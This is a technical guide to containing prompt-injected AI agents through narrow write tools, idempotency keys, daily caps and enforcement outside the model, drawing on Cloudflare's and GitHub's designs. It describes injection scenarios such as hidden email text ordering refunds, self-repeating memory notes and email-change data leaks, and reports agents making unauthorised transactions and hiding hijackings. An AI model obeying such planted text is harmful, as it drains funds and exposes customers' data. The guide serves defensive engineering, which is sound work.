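# Limiting what a prompt-injected agent can write: narrow write tools, idempotency keys and daily caps

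## What prompt injection does to an agent that can write

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model. The attacker plants text where the model will read it, such as in an email, a web page or a shared document, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's. With a chatbot, the usual result is a wrong answer. An agent is a language model that acts through tools and chooses each next step from what it has read so far, so a successful injection can make it send a payment, delete a file or message a customer.

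No known defence reliably prevents prompt injection. Companies that deploy agents can still limit the damage with ordinary code outside the model. This code can restrict the agent to a short list of low-risk actions, use keys to stop the same action from taking effect twice, and cap how much the agent may do in an hour or a day.

### How an email becomes a refund

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of tools, such as one that looks up an order. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. A separate program, the executor, checks the request and either carries it out or refuses it. The executor then adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as running until the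 agent reaches its goal or meets a stopping condition, with people checking far less often than the agent acts.

A write is a tool call that changes something outside the model, such as a record, a message, a file or a payment, rather than only fetching information. Every write has to pass through the executor. The executor is the natural place to enforce a limit because an attacker's email cannot change its code, even if the email changes the model's tool calls.

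For example, an online shop's support desk might run an agent that reads customer emails and can make four kinds of writes: tag a ticket, add an internal note, draft a reply, and refund an existing order up to $25. The agent issues 40 refunds on an average day and 60 on the busiest day. The average refund is $12, so refunds cost the shop about $480 on an average day.

In an ordinary run, a customer writes that a mug arrived broken. The shop's software combines the shop's instructions, the tool descriptions, the ticket and the email into one long text and passes it to the model. The model produces a call to look up the order, then a call to refund $12, then a draft apology. The executor checks the refund and sends it to the payment provider.

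Suppose the email contains another paragraph, perhaps in white letters on a white background. It looks like a notice from the shop's management and tells the agent to refund a list of other orders before closing the ticket. The software puts that paragraph into the same long text as everything else. If the model follows it, the next output is a refund call for the first order on the list, followed by one for the second. Each call is well formed, and nothing in it shows which sentence prompted it. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test in which hidden text of this kind took over an unguarded email summariser every time.

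Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. With a database, a programmer can send a command and a customer's name through separate channels, so the database never runs the name as a command. A model's input is one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the markers that separate the developer's instructions from a stranger's email are tokens in that sequence too. Training makes a model more likely to prioritize text after the right marker, but an attacker can search for wording that defeats this tendency. According to Syed and colleagues, current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text, and agents read untrusted text as part of their normal work.

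Security researchers call this version of the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker never speaks to the agent directly. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, also calls it agent hijacking.

### Why filters and training do not suffice

Developers have tried to stop injections with training, filters and better prompts, and many of these defences did very well in their first tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. Most of the original evaluations had used a fixed list of known attack strings or a weak automated search. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker studies the defence, tries something and adjusts based on the result. Their attacks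 came from gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model proposed the mutations, and a competition with more than 500 human participants.

The simplest defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input with special delimiters to distinguish trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for agents, had success rates as low as 1% against these defences. The adaptive search raised the attack success rate above 95% for both.

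Defences that train the model to resist injections did no better. Meta SecAlign had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the same benchmark, and the search raised it to 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded against StruQ, another trained defence, in every case the researchers tried, often with text that imitated the developer's instructions.

Filters are separate models that inspect the input and block whatever looks like an attack. Of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, three let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Filtering is hard because an attack can read like routine office work. One successful text presented deleting a file as the way to log a calendar change under company policy. A filter strict enough to catch it would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

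The last group of defenses relies on something the attacker is not supposed to know. MELON, for example, runs the model a second time with a harmless dummy task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear in both runs. The search bypassed MELON 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the method, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

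These attackers had a great deal of computing power, and in the filter tests the search could see the filter's confidence score after each try. A stranger writing to a support desk may lack these advantages. But the human participants had only limited information and feedback, and on the subset of scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared the two, the humans collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The researchers still think filters are worth deploying because they stop unsophisticated attacks using few resources.

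Models have improved a lot since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests with GPT-Red, the automated attacker it had also used to train Astra, so the outside evaluation in the same document is more informative. Gray Swan, a security company, ran 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the attacks succeeded against Astra in an estimated 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

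Other recent models do even better on Gray Swan's tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the most resistant model on Gray Swan's public tracker and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL as the least, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the tracker's figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

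A second benchmark makes the low figures look less settled. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* hides attacks inside long office tasks, such as the analysis of a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks and built the benchmark to succeed against the best models, so it has a reason to show high numbers. The table sets figures from the two companies' tests side by side for six models:

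| Model | Gray Swan's tests, within 15 attempts | Gray Swan figure reported by | Office tasks, PromptArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | iAfrica | 4.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% | iAfrica | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | The Decoder | 10.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Fakti.bg | 50.0% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, and the Gray Swan figures may come from different sets of attacks. Still, Opus 5's score varies from 0% to 2% to 10% across three settings. A shop cannot estimate its own risk from any of these numbers, because its emails, tools and attackers differ from those in the tests.

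An attacker does not have to stop at 15 attempts. Sending an email costs almost nothing, and the attacker can tell which wording worked when a refund arrives. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, the complement of OpenAI's internal figure, about 330 emails would give the attacker even odds. Real attempts are not independent, and this calculation overstates the danger. According to figures VentureBeat reported for the older Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time against an agent operating a graphical interface without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one would almost certainly succeed long before the 200th, but the measured rate by then was 78.6%. Attacks evidently keep failing in some scenarios and eventually succeed in the rest.

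*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large public competition that Gray Swan designed with the UK and US government institutes and with laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Contestants had to hijack an agent and hide the hijacking from its user. In total, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. The concealment matters for a support desk because a manager might hope to notice an attack by reading the agent's replies.

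### Limiting what a successful injection can do

Trade reporting on the large providers, such as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, separates measures that prevent an attack, measures that detect it and measures that reduce its impact. Training and filters are mostly prevention, since they lower the chance that a hostile email changes what the agent does. Limits on writes don't change that chance, but they reduce the damage from each successful attack. The expected damage from an attempt is the chance that it succeeds multiplied by the damage a success does. A shop that cuts the success rate of injections from 10% to 2% has made a real gain, but 2% is still far too high if one success can empty the account.

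Unlike a filter, a limit in the executor also gives a result that does not depend on wording. The executor compares an amount with $25, and the result is the same however persuasive the email was. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in their paper on design patterns for agents, start from a similar premise that once an agent has read untrusted text, its design should keep that text from triggering consequential actions. But the executor cannot judge intent, so it will pass a $20 refund whether an attacker or a broken mug caused it.

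A narrow list of writes limits which kinds of action the agent can take. The support agent can refund an existing order up to $25, but it has no tool for sending money to a new account. An idempotency key identifies one intended action, so if a second request arrives with the same key, the payment system does not pay again. Rate limits restrict how much the agent can do in a minute or an hour, and daily caps restrict the total for a day.

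Each of these limits is weak alone. Suppose the shop capped refunds at 60 a day but let the agent choose any amount. A single refund of $40,000 would go through. With a $25 ceiling on each refund but no daily cap, an injection that refunded 2,000 old orders overnight would cost the shop $50,000. With both limits, the most the shop could lose in a day is 60 refunds of $25, or $1,500.

Even with a daily cap, an agent without idempotency keys could send one customer the same $25 refund sixty times, leaving the shop's genuine customers without refunds until the next day. Keys alone do little against an attacker with a list of orders, since the refund for each order has its own key. The cap also depends on limiting which writes the agent can make. If the agent also had a general tool for editing the shop's database, an injection could use it to grant store credit, which wouldn't count toward the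 refund cap.

### Loops with and without an attacker

Repetition can turn a small permitted write into a large loss, even when nobody intends harm. Suppose a payment provider issues a refund but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent receives an error and tries again. If the same thing happens on the second attempt, a third attempt leaves the customer with three refunds. Syed and colleagues give a loop that causes 10,000 unintended calls to outside services as an example of resource exhaustion. Agents also make single unwanted payments without an attacker's involvement. In simulated office work that OpenAI had deliberately filled with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking records, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, even though a policy told it when to ask for confirmation.

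In an injected loop, planted text makes the agent repeat actions or start further runs without end. The email to the support desk might tell the agent to look up the most recent orders, refund each one and begin again. It might also tell the agent to leave an internal note repeating the instruction, so that the next run on the same ticket reads it.

The executor applies the same limits whether a loop is accidental or caused by an attacker, so the sixty-first refund fails either way. An accidental loop tends to repeat one request with the same order and amount, which is the case that idempotency keys handle best. An attacker, who chooses the arguments, can vary the order number so that every request looks new, set each amount at exactly $25, and spread the requests over the day to stay under an hourly limit. The average refund of $12 is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would cost.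 To plan for an attack, the shop has to assume that every refund its rules permit will be for the full $25.

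## Deciding which writes the agent may make

Because the executor cannot distinguish an attacker's refund from a genuine one, the shop must choose the agent's writes as if an attacker might use any of them. The shop first lists every write that the agent's credentials (the passwords and access keys behind its tools) allow, and scores each by the harm it could do. It then permits the write, restricts it to certain targets or values, turns it into a draft that a person must release, or removes it.

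Developers who don't decide which writes an agent may make risk "excessive agency", a term used by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes ranked lists of software risks. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that lets unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output cause damaging actions, whatever caused the model to malfunction. OWASP traces it to three root causes. A tool has excessive functionality when it can do more than the job needs. For example, a help-desk connector that tags tickets might also be able to delete them. A tool has excessive permissions when its account can do more than the tool needs. In OWASP's example, a tool for reading a database logs in with an account that can also insert, change and delete records. An agent has excessive autonomy when it can take a high-impact action that nobody checks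 first.

OWASP illustrates all three with an assistant that summarises a person's email through an extension that can also send messages. A hostile email makes the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. An extension that only reads mail would prevent this, as would a login with read-only access or a rule that the user presses "send" on every message. OWASP lists rate limits and monitoring separately, as measures that reduce the damage from excessive agency but do not prevent it.

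Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the LLM Top 10 that OWASP (2026) published on August 3. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a practitioner vote made up three-quarters of the ranking's weight. The rest came from 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, and the two sources agreed on excessive agency. Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) finds the same root causes and much the same remedies in the old and new editions.

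### Listing every write

The list should start from the credentials, because the agent's tools show only what its developers meant it to do. Suppose the shop's help-desk key can tag, annotate and delete tickets, draft and send replies, and edit the templates that staff use for common answers. Its payment key can refund any order in any amount and pay money into any bank account. All of these writes go on the list, even if no tool uses them yet, because a later update to a tool or a flaw in one could expose them.

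Indirect writes are easier to miss. Adding the tag "refund-approved" to a ticket might trigger a payment, because many help desks let staff create rules that act when a particular tag appears. A tool that fetches web pages can leak data, because whoever runs the site sees the address it requests, and an injection could put a customer's phone number in that address. A tool that runs any shell command can make any write that its account can. OWASP advises developers to replace such open-ended tools with narrow ones, for example a tool that can only write one kind of file.

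Software that scans for dangerous tools finds only some of them. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets agents call tools offered by programs known as MCP servers. For *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026), two people reviewed 40 MCP server repositories and found 319 destructive tools, of which the study's automated extractor had flagged 54. Many of the tools it missed came from framework wrappers or from code that generates tools from a table, so a search for the usual declarations did not find them.

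The list can also go out of date. The current Model Context Protocol specification, *Tools* (2026), allows a server to change the tools it offers. A shop that approves a whole server therefore also approves any tools the server adds later. It is safer to approve tools by name and refuse the rest until someone has reviewed them.

### What MCP's annotations are worth

MCP lets the developer of a tool attach four annotations about its behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* gives their meanings and the values a client should assume when they are missing:

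| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool can make destructive changes, not only additions | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

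A client that follows the cautious defaults assumes an unlabelled tool may destroy data, do more harm if repeated and reach outsiders. If the client trusts the server, it can use the annotations to skip the confirmation for a read-only tool or show a warning before a destructive one.

But an annotation is only a claim by whoever wrote the server. A malicious developer can set readOnlyHint to true on a tool that deletes files, and the protocol would not stop the deletion. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Honest developers also make mistakes when describing their tools. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026), a study of tools whose descriptions do not match their code, recommends that clients vet tools and filter them through an allow-list before the model sees them.

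Many tools carry no useful annotation. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026), only 325 of 1,856 tools had any. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools on public servers and found destructiveHint on 65.8% of them, but most of those were also marked read-only, which makes destructiveHint meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a classification that applied, and 3.1% declared a destructive operation. A client also can't assume that the server will ask for confirmation before a destructive operation. *When Neither Side Confirms* estimates that about 90% of destructive tools run without any confirmation on the server's side, though the estimate relies heavily on a close reading of 40 repositories.

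Even a truthful annotation leaves out much of what the shop needs to know. A refund tool could truthfully set destructiveHint to false, because it adds a refund record and deletes nothing. The annotation is also the same for a $5 refund and a $5,000 one. The Model Context Protocol blog advises developers to use annotations for the user interface and to keep safety guarantees in deterministic controls. The shop can safely use annotations even from an untrusted server if they can only make its rules stricter, because a false warning then leads only to an unnecessary check.

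### Six questions for scoring a write

The shop can score each write from 0 to 2 on six questions. A 0 means no harm, a 1 means harm the shop could repair or absorb, and a 2 means harm it could not. The shop should judge each write by its highest score, because a total can rank a severe harm below several minor ones. A payment to a stranger's bank account scores 2 for money, 2 for being irreversible and 0 on everything else, for a total of 4, while a write that scores 1 on all six questions totals 6.

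If nothing scores above 1, the shop can permit the write. If something scores 2, the shop should first look for a restriction that lowers the score. If it finds none, it can turn the write into a draft, but only if staff have time to read each one. Otherwise it removes the write.

Whether the agent should be allowed to make a write depends partly on whether staff can undo it. They can remove a wrong tag with one click, but they cannot recall an email, and to recover a refund they must ask the customer to pay it back. Staff also need to undo the write in time. Restoring a deleted delivery address is little help if the parcel has already gone to the wrong place.

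Whether to allow a write depends partly on who will see it. A false statement about a product reaches a few employees if it is in an internal note, but on the shop's public help page it reaches every visitor, and some of them will act on it.

Whether to allow a write depends partly on whether it could leak private data. For example, a reply to one customer could include another customer's home address. Free text is the most obvious way to leak data, but links and images can leak it too. If the recipient's email program loads an image automatically, the image's URL can carry data to the attacker's server.

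Whether the agent may make a write depends partly on whether the write moves money. A refund obviously does, but so does issuing a discount code, adding store credit, or marking a parcel as lost when that makes the warehouse send a replacement.

Whether to allow a write depends partly on whether it starts another agent or workflow. For example, moving a ticket to the returns queue might start a second agent that books a courier. One permitted write then causes several more, possibly with credentials that the support agent does not have.

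When deciding which writes to allow, developers are most likely to overlook whether an agent will later read the written text as an instruction, because such a write may have no immediate effect. For example, some agents read a memory file at the start of each run. An injection that adds a line to this file can steer every later run, long after someone has deleted the email that carried the injection.

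NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* covers coding agents, which edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers it mandatory to block an agent from changing any of its application's configuration files, even inside the folder where it is working. The software should not let the user approve such a change either, so the user has to edit the file by hand.

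NVIDIA gives two reasons. Files such as CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules contain standing instructions, so an attacker who edits them can keep shaping the agent's behaviour. Other configuration files define hooks, commands that run automatically on certain events, often outside the agent's sandbox. A malicious hook in a shared code repository can affect everyone who copies the repository. NVIDIA also warns that people who have to approve actions all day may start approving them without looking, and carelessly approving a single write to one of these files could give an attacker control of the computer.

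NVIDIA is less strict about ordinary files, which the agent may read and write freely inside its working folder. Outside that folder, company rules block the most sensitive files even if the user approves, a short list allows specific operations the work requires, and the user decides on anything else case by case. On a support desk, the equivalents of configuration files are the agent's prompt, the automation rules and the saved reply templates, and only staff should edit them.

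### Cloudflare's WriteGuard

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, similarly sorts the writes made by its employees' agents. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson introduce the system with an invented engineer called Joe, whose background agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon because its prompt was slightly too broad. Joe has also been closing tickets by hand, and the ticketing system records both his changes and his agents' under his name. It takes half an hour to find which agent is responsible, and afterwards nobody can easily separate its changes from Joe's.

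WriteGuard sits between the agents and Cloudflare's internal MCP servers, of which there are now 27. All of them began as read-only. For every tool, the server's owners set a risk tier, whether the tool is enabled, and how to label what it writes. The four tiers are:

- Read Only: searching issues, or reading a merge request (a proposed code change).
- Minimal Impact: adding a reaction, marking a notification as read, or subscribing to an issue.
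- Contained Write: adding a comment, creating a merge request, or updating a field of an issue.
- Critical: merging code, triggering a production deployment, or deleting records in bulk.

Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe how WriteGuard handles three calls to GitLab, where Cloudflare keeps code. When an agent reads a merge request, WriteGuard passes the call through unchanged. When the agent comments on one, WriteGuard adds a label to the comment and records the event. Cloudflare has disabled the merge tool, so when the agent tries to merge the code, WriteGuard blocks the call before its handler (the code that would do the merging) runs, and logs the attempt. Merges at Cloudflare typically trigger a deployment, so the company wants a person to make them.

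WriteGuard labels what agents write because Cloudflare's agents work with their users' permissions. Joe's agent cannot close a ticket that Joe could not close, but other software receives only Joe's credentials. The label adds the client and session, so a colleague reading a comment knows that an agent wrote it on Joe's behalf. The audit log covers all the connected servers. Each entry records the server, tool, tier, user, client and duration, and whether the call succeeded, failed or was blocked. WriteGuard leaves out values it classifies as secret. It sends the entries in the background so that the agent does not have to wait. Cloudflare has not yet decided what delivery guarantees outside customers will need from the log.

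WriteGuard's tiers apply to tools, regardless of how many writes the agent makes with them. Closing a ticket updates a field, so it is a Contained Write. As Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe it, WriteGuard would label and log Joe's thousands of closures, which would make the cleanup much easier, but the tier alone would not stop them.

### The support desk's list

The table applies the six questions to the writes that the shop's credentials allow, before any restriction:

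| Write | Undo | Audience | Private data | Money | Starts a workflow | Read later as instruction | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag a ticket with any text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | Restrict to a fixed set of tags that trigger nothing |
| Add an internal note | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Restrict to labelled plain text that later runs do not receive |
| Draft a reply | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Permit |
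| Send a reply | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Turn into a draft |
| Refund any order, any amount | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Restrict to existing orders, up to $25 |
| Pay into a bank account | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| Delete a ticket | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Remove |
| Edit saved reply templates | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Remove |

Refunds and bank payments have the same scores but get different decisions. A refund can go only to someone who has paid the shop, and a $25 ceiling makes a wrong one affordable, so both of its scores of 2 fall to 1. The shop still cannot get a wrong refund back, so the lower scores depend on the daily cap. No similar restriction would make payments to new bank accounts safe, and the agent does not need them to answer customers.

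The agent could have drafted ticket deletions for staff to approve, but staff rarely need to delete tickets, and approving a deletion takes about as long as making one. A draft reply still scores 1 for private data because a hurried employee might send it without noticing that it contains another customer's details. The finished list goes into the executor's settings, much as developers declare a workflow's permitted writes in GitHub's safe outputs feature.

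Scoring writes one at a time can miss harm that requires two of them. Suppose the shop considers letting the agent correct a customer's email address and resend an order confirmation. Each write looks harmless alone, because the system keeps the old email address for staff to restore and the confirmation goes only to the customer who placed the order. If the agent can do both, an attacker can use an injection to make it replace the customer's email address with the attacker's and then resend the confirmation, revealing the customer's name, home address and purchases. The shop should allow only one of these writes, or have the executor refuse to resend anything for a week after an email address change.

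An injected note that repeats the attacker's instructions has no effect until another run reads it. If the agent could also apply a tag that starts a run, each run could repeat the note and start the next. Either of the restrictions in the table would break this loop.

The developer Simon Willison calls a common version of the problem the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Model Context Protocol's blog reports a demonstration in which researchers combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. It concludes that risk is a property of the whole session, since users routinely combine tools from several servers. A support agent already reads customer records and strangers' emails, so any write that reaches an outsider completes the trifecta.

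A short list makes these combinations much easier to check. Four writes form six pairs. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* reports a median of 11 tools per server. Those 11 tools form 55 pairs, and the 22 tools on two such servers form 231. Some attacks need three steps, so checking every pair does not prove a list safe.

### What a narrow list costs

These limits prevent the shop's agent from doing a good deal of useful work. It cannot answer a simple question overnight, because its drafts are not sent until someone arrives. It cannot refund a $30 lamp or correct a misspelled address. Because later runs do not receive its notes, it has to work out a long-running complaint from the beginning each time.

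But demand for write tools is growing. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools, in which tools that directly change outside systems grew from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. After gaining some experience with read-only tools, Cloudflare's employees also asked for tools that could act.

Some practitioners reject narrow lists altogether. Larry Maccherone of Lumenize told ReversingLabs that restricting an agent also reduces its ability to find and repair security gaps, and that companies should invest in detecting failures quickly so the system can adapt. His argument is reasonable for an agent that maintains software, where a bad change may be easy to reverse. It is much weaker for refunds and emails, because detecting the failure a minute later does not recover the money or unsend the message.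 In the same article, Dave Hayes of FusionAuth prefers to limit what a fooled agent can reach, because permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not.

A wider list of permitted writes is easiest to defend when the agent reads only text that trusted employees wrote, though an employee who pastes in a customer's email would break that condition. It is also defensible when staff can fully undo the write and would notice a problem in time. In other cases, the shop can compare the savings with the possible loss. Suppose staff handle five refunds a day between $25 and $50, each takes ten minutes, and an hour of their time costs $20. Raising the agent's ceiling from $25 to $50 would save about $17 a day, or roughly $6,000 a year. With a cap of 60 refunds a day, it would also raise the worst daily loss from $1,500 to $3,000. The savings would cover the extra loss from about four days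 a year on which an attack reached the cap, so a shop that expects fewer such days could reasonably raise the ceiling.

The same calculation does not work for free-text replies, because nobody can cap the cost of leaked customer data. But many customers only want to know where their parcel is, and the shop could let the agent answer them with a narrower tool. The tool would send a fixed "where is my order" message to the address on the order, and the executor would fill in the tracking number from the shop's own records. The agent would choose the order but none of the words, so an injection could at worst send customers a tracking message they had not asked for.

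## Enforcing the write list outside the model

The agent's prompt alone can't reliably enforce the shop's write list. A line such as "Never refund more than $25" is the simplest way to apply the list, and the agent would usually follow it, but nothing else stops the refund if an email gets the model to ignore the rule. Leaving a tool out of the prompt does not disable it either. If an attacker's email supplies the tool's name and arguments, the model can still write the call, and an executor that doesn't check whether the tool is allowed will run it.

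The write list works only if the program that makes the writes rejects any write that isn't on it. tianpan.co's *Policy-as-Code for Agents* (2026) likewise keeps the model out of the decision. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), which covers agents that write to code repositories, forbids developers to rely on prompt instructions instead of checking a comment's target when the write happens.

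### Keeping the write credential away from the agent

An executor can enforce the list only if the agent has no other way to write. Suppose the payment key is in a settings file and the agent has a tool that runs shell commands. An injection could make the agent read the key and call the payment provider directly, bypassing the executor. GitHub's *Under the hood* lists places where a hijacked agent could find credentials, including configuration files, login keys, logs and the folder where Linux exposes details of running programs. The agent could then post the credentials in a public comment.

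The remedy is privilege separation: splitting a system into parts with different permissions, so that an attacker who takes over one part does not gain the permissions of the others. The shop would run the agent and the executor as separate programs under separate accounts. The agent's program gets a key that can only read tickets and orders. The executor gets the keys for tagging, annotating, drafting and refunding. A firewall stops the agent's program from reaching the payment provider, and the agent can send the executor only structured requests.

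GitHub keeps even the language model's key away from the agent. A separate proxy adds the key to each request to the model's provider. Keeping secrets from coding agents is harder because they need compilers and many of the machine's files. GitHub gives them read-only access to the machine's file system and covers selected folders with empty ones. A support agent that needs no shell can avoid most of this work.

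The agent's read access also needs limits, to keep one customer's details out of a draft to another. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a customer-service agent should have no access to other users' data during a session. On the support desk, the program that fetches records would return only those of the customer whose ticket is open.

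The executor should also refuse a write when it cannot complete a check, for example because the order database is down. Engineers call this failing closed. It may delay a customer's refund by an hour, but it prevents an attacker from bypassing the check by overloading the database.

### How GitHub's safe outputs work

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on code repositories. An agent might read each new issue (a bug report or a request) and label it. Anyone can open an issue on a public repository, so this agent, like the support agent, reads text written by strangers.

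Safe outputs is the feature that handles the agent's writes. The developer who sets up a workflow names the types of write the agent may make, and GitHub's *Safe Outputs* documents the restrictions available for each. For example, a workflow can allow only the labels "bug" and "enhancement", or let the agent close only issues whose titles start with "[bot]". If the developer allows the agent to remove labels but forgets to list which ones, the agent can remove any label.

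The agent runs with a read-only token. To post a comment, it calls a tool on a small MCP server, which checks the request's format, adds it as a line to a file and reports success before the comment is posted. When the agent finishes, GitHub Actions stores the file, and a separate job with write permission downloads it. The specification forbids sending requests through network connections or shared folders because stored files provide an audit log and evidence of tampering. Each writing job should also have only the permissions its type of write needs, so a job that creates issues cannot change code.

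The writing job then takes the requests through seven stages in a fixed order. A request that fails any of the first six is never executed.

| Stage | What it refuses or changes |
|---|---|
| Schema | Refuses a request with a missing field or a value of the wrong type |
| Count limit | Refuses every request of a type if the run made more than its maximum |
| Sanitisation | Removes invisible characters, disarms commands and unauthorised mentions of users, and refuses text it cannot make safe |
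| Link domains | Replaces links to domains outside the workflow's list, if the workflow has one |
| Target repository | Refuses a write to a repository that the workflow does not permit |
| References | Refuses a request that depends on an item it cannot find |
| Execution | Calls GitHub's interface for programs and reports an error if the call fails |

Suppose a stranger opens an issue and uses hidden text to tell the agent to post a link to a fake login page on 20 other issues. All 20 requests are well formed, so they pass the schema stage. But the workflow permits only one comment per run, so the count limit rejects all 20.

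A more careful attacker asks for a single comment, containing a link, on the repository's most popular issue. The writing job removes the link if the workflow lists permitted domains, but by default there is no such list. Unless the developer has configured it otherwise, the writing job takes the issue number from the event that started the run and ignores any number the agent supplies, so the comment is posted on the attacker's own issue instead.

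Refusing the whole batch prevents half-finished work, but it also lets an attacker block legitimate writes. If an injection adds a second comment to a run, the writing job refuses both. A support desk could reasonably accept this, since staff should review a run with several refund requests on one ticket.

The specification is still a working draft, and it contradicts itself about which repositories the writing job may target. One passage requires the job to refuse all other repositories if the workflow has no list of permitted ones. Another describes an empty list as imposing no restriction. Developers should therefore list the permitted repositories explicitly and check that a request to write to an unlisted one fails.

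GitHub acknowledges that several risks remain. A hijacked agent can still post plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and a leaked password in an unfamiliar format may get past the scan for secrets. A badly written list may permit the wrong repository. Anyone who takes over the repository that holds the workflow can rewrite the rules. The shop faces the same risk if someone with a stolen employee account can edit the executor's settings.

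Another admitted risk is that the program that proposes code changes, which holds a GitHub token, works in a folder the agent can also write to. A hijacked agent could plant a subfolder there with a false configuration file, so that the program treats it as a copy of a different repository. GitHub makes the program consult a list created before the agent ran and check the target against the permitted repositories before it sends any code. Even so, GitHub says a planted folder could redirect a permitted write to a different folder, which would let the agent control what the program sends. A trusted program offers much less protection if it relies on files the agent can edit.

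The same concern applies to the memory that agents carry from one run to the next. GitHub sorts runs into four levels of trust, from "merged", for content that has passed code review, down to "none". A run can read memory from its own level and from higher ones, but runs at higher levels can never read what it writes. The shop's rule is stricter, since no later run receives the agent's notes.

### Narrowing the refund tool

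A developer in a hurry might give the support agent one general tool for everything the payment provider offers. Its schema, the description of the arguments it accepts, could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "call_payments_api",
  "description": "Send a request to the payments API",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["method", "path"],
    "properties": {
      "method": {"type": "string"},
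      "path": {"type": "string"},
      "body": {"type": "object"}
    }
  }
}
```

This schema accepts any operation the payment key allows. The model could use it to refund a mug or to send $40,000 to a new bank account. The executor could check for dangerous combinations of path and body, but its checks would have to cover all of them, including operations the provider adds later.

A narrower tool leaves the model only the choices it needs to make:

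```json
{
  "name": "refund_ticket_order",
  "description": "Refund the order linked to the open ticket",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "required": ["amount_cents", "reason"],
    "properties": {
      "amount_cents": {
        "type": "integer",
        "minimum": 1,
        "maximum": 2500
      },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "missing", "late", "wrong_item"]
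      }
    },
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The model can set the amount and the reason but not the order or the recipient, because the schema has no field for either and its last line rejects extra fields. The minimum amount matters as much as the maximum, since some payment systems might treat a negative refund as a charge.

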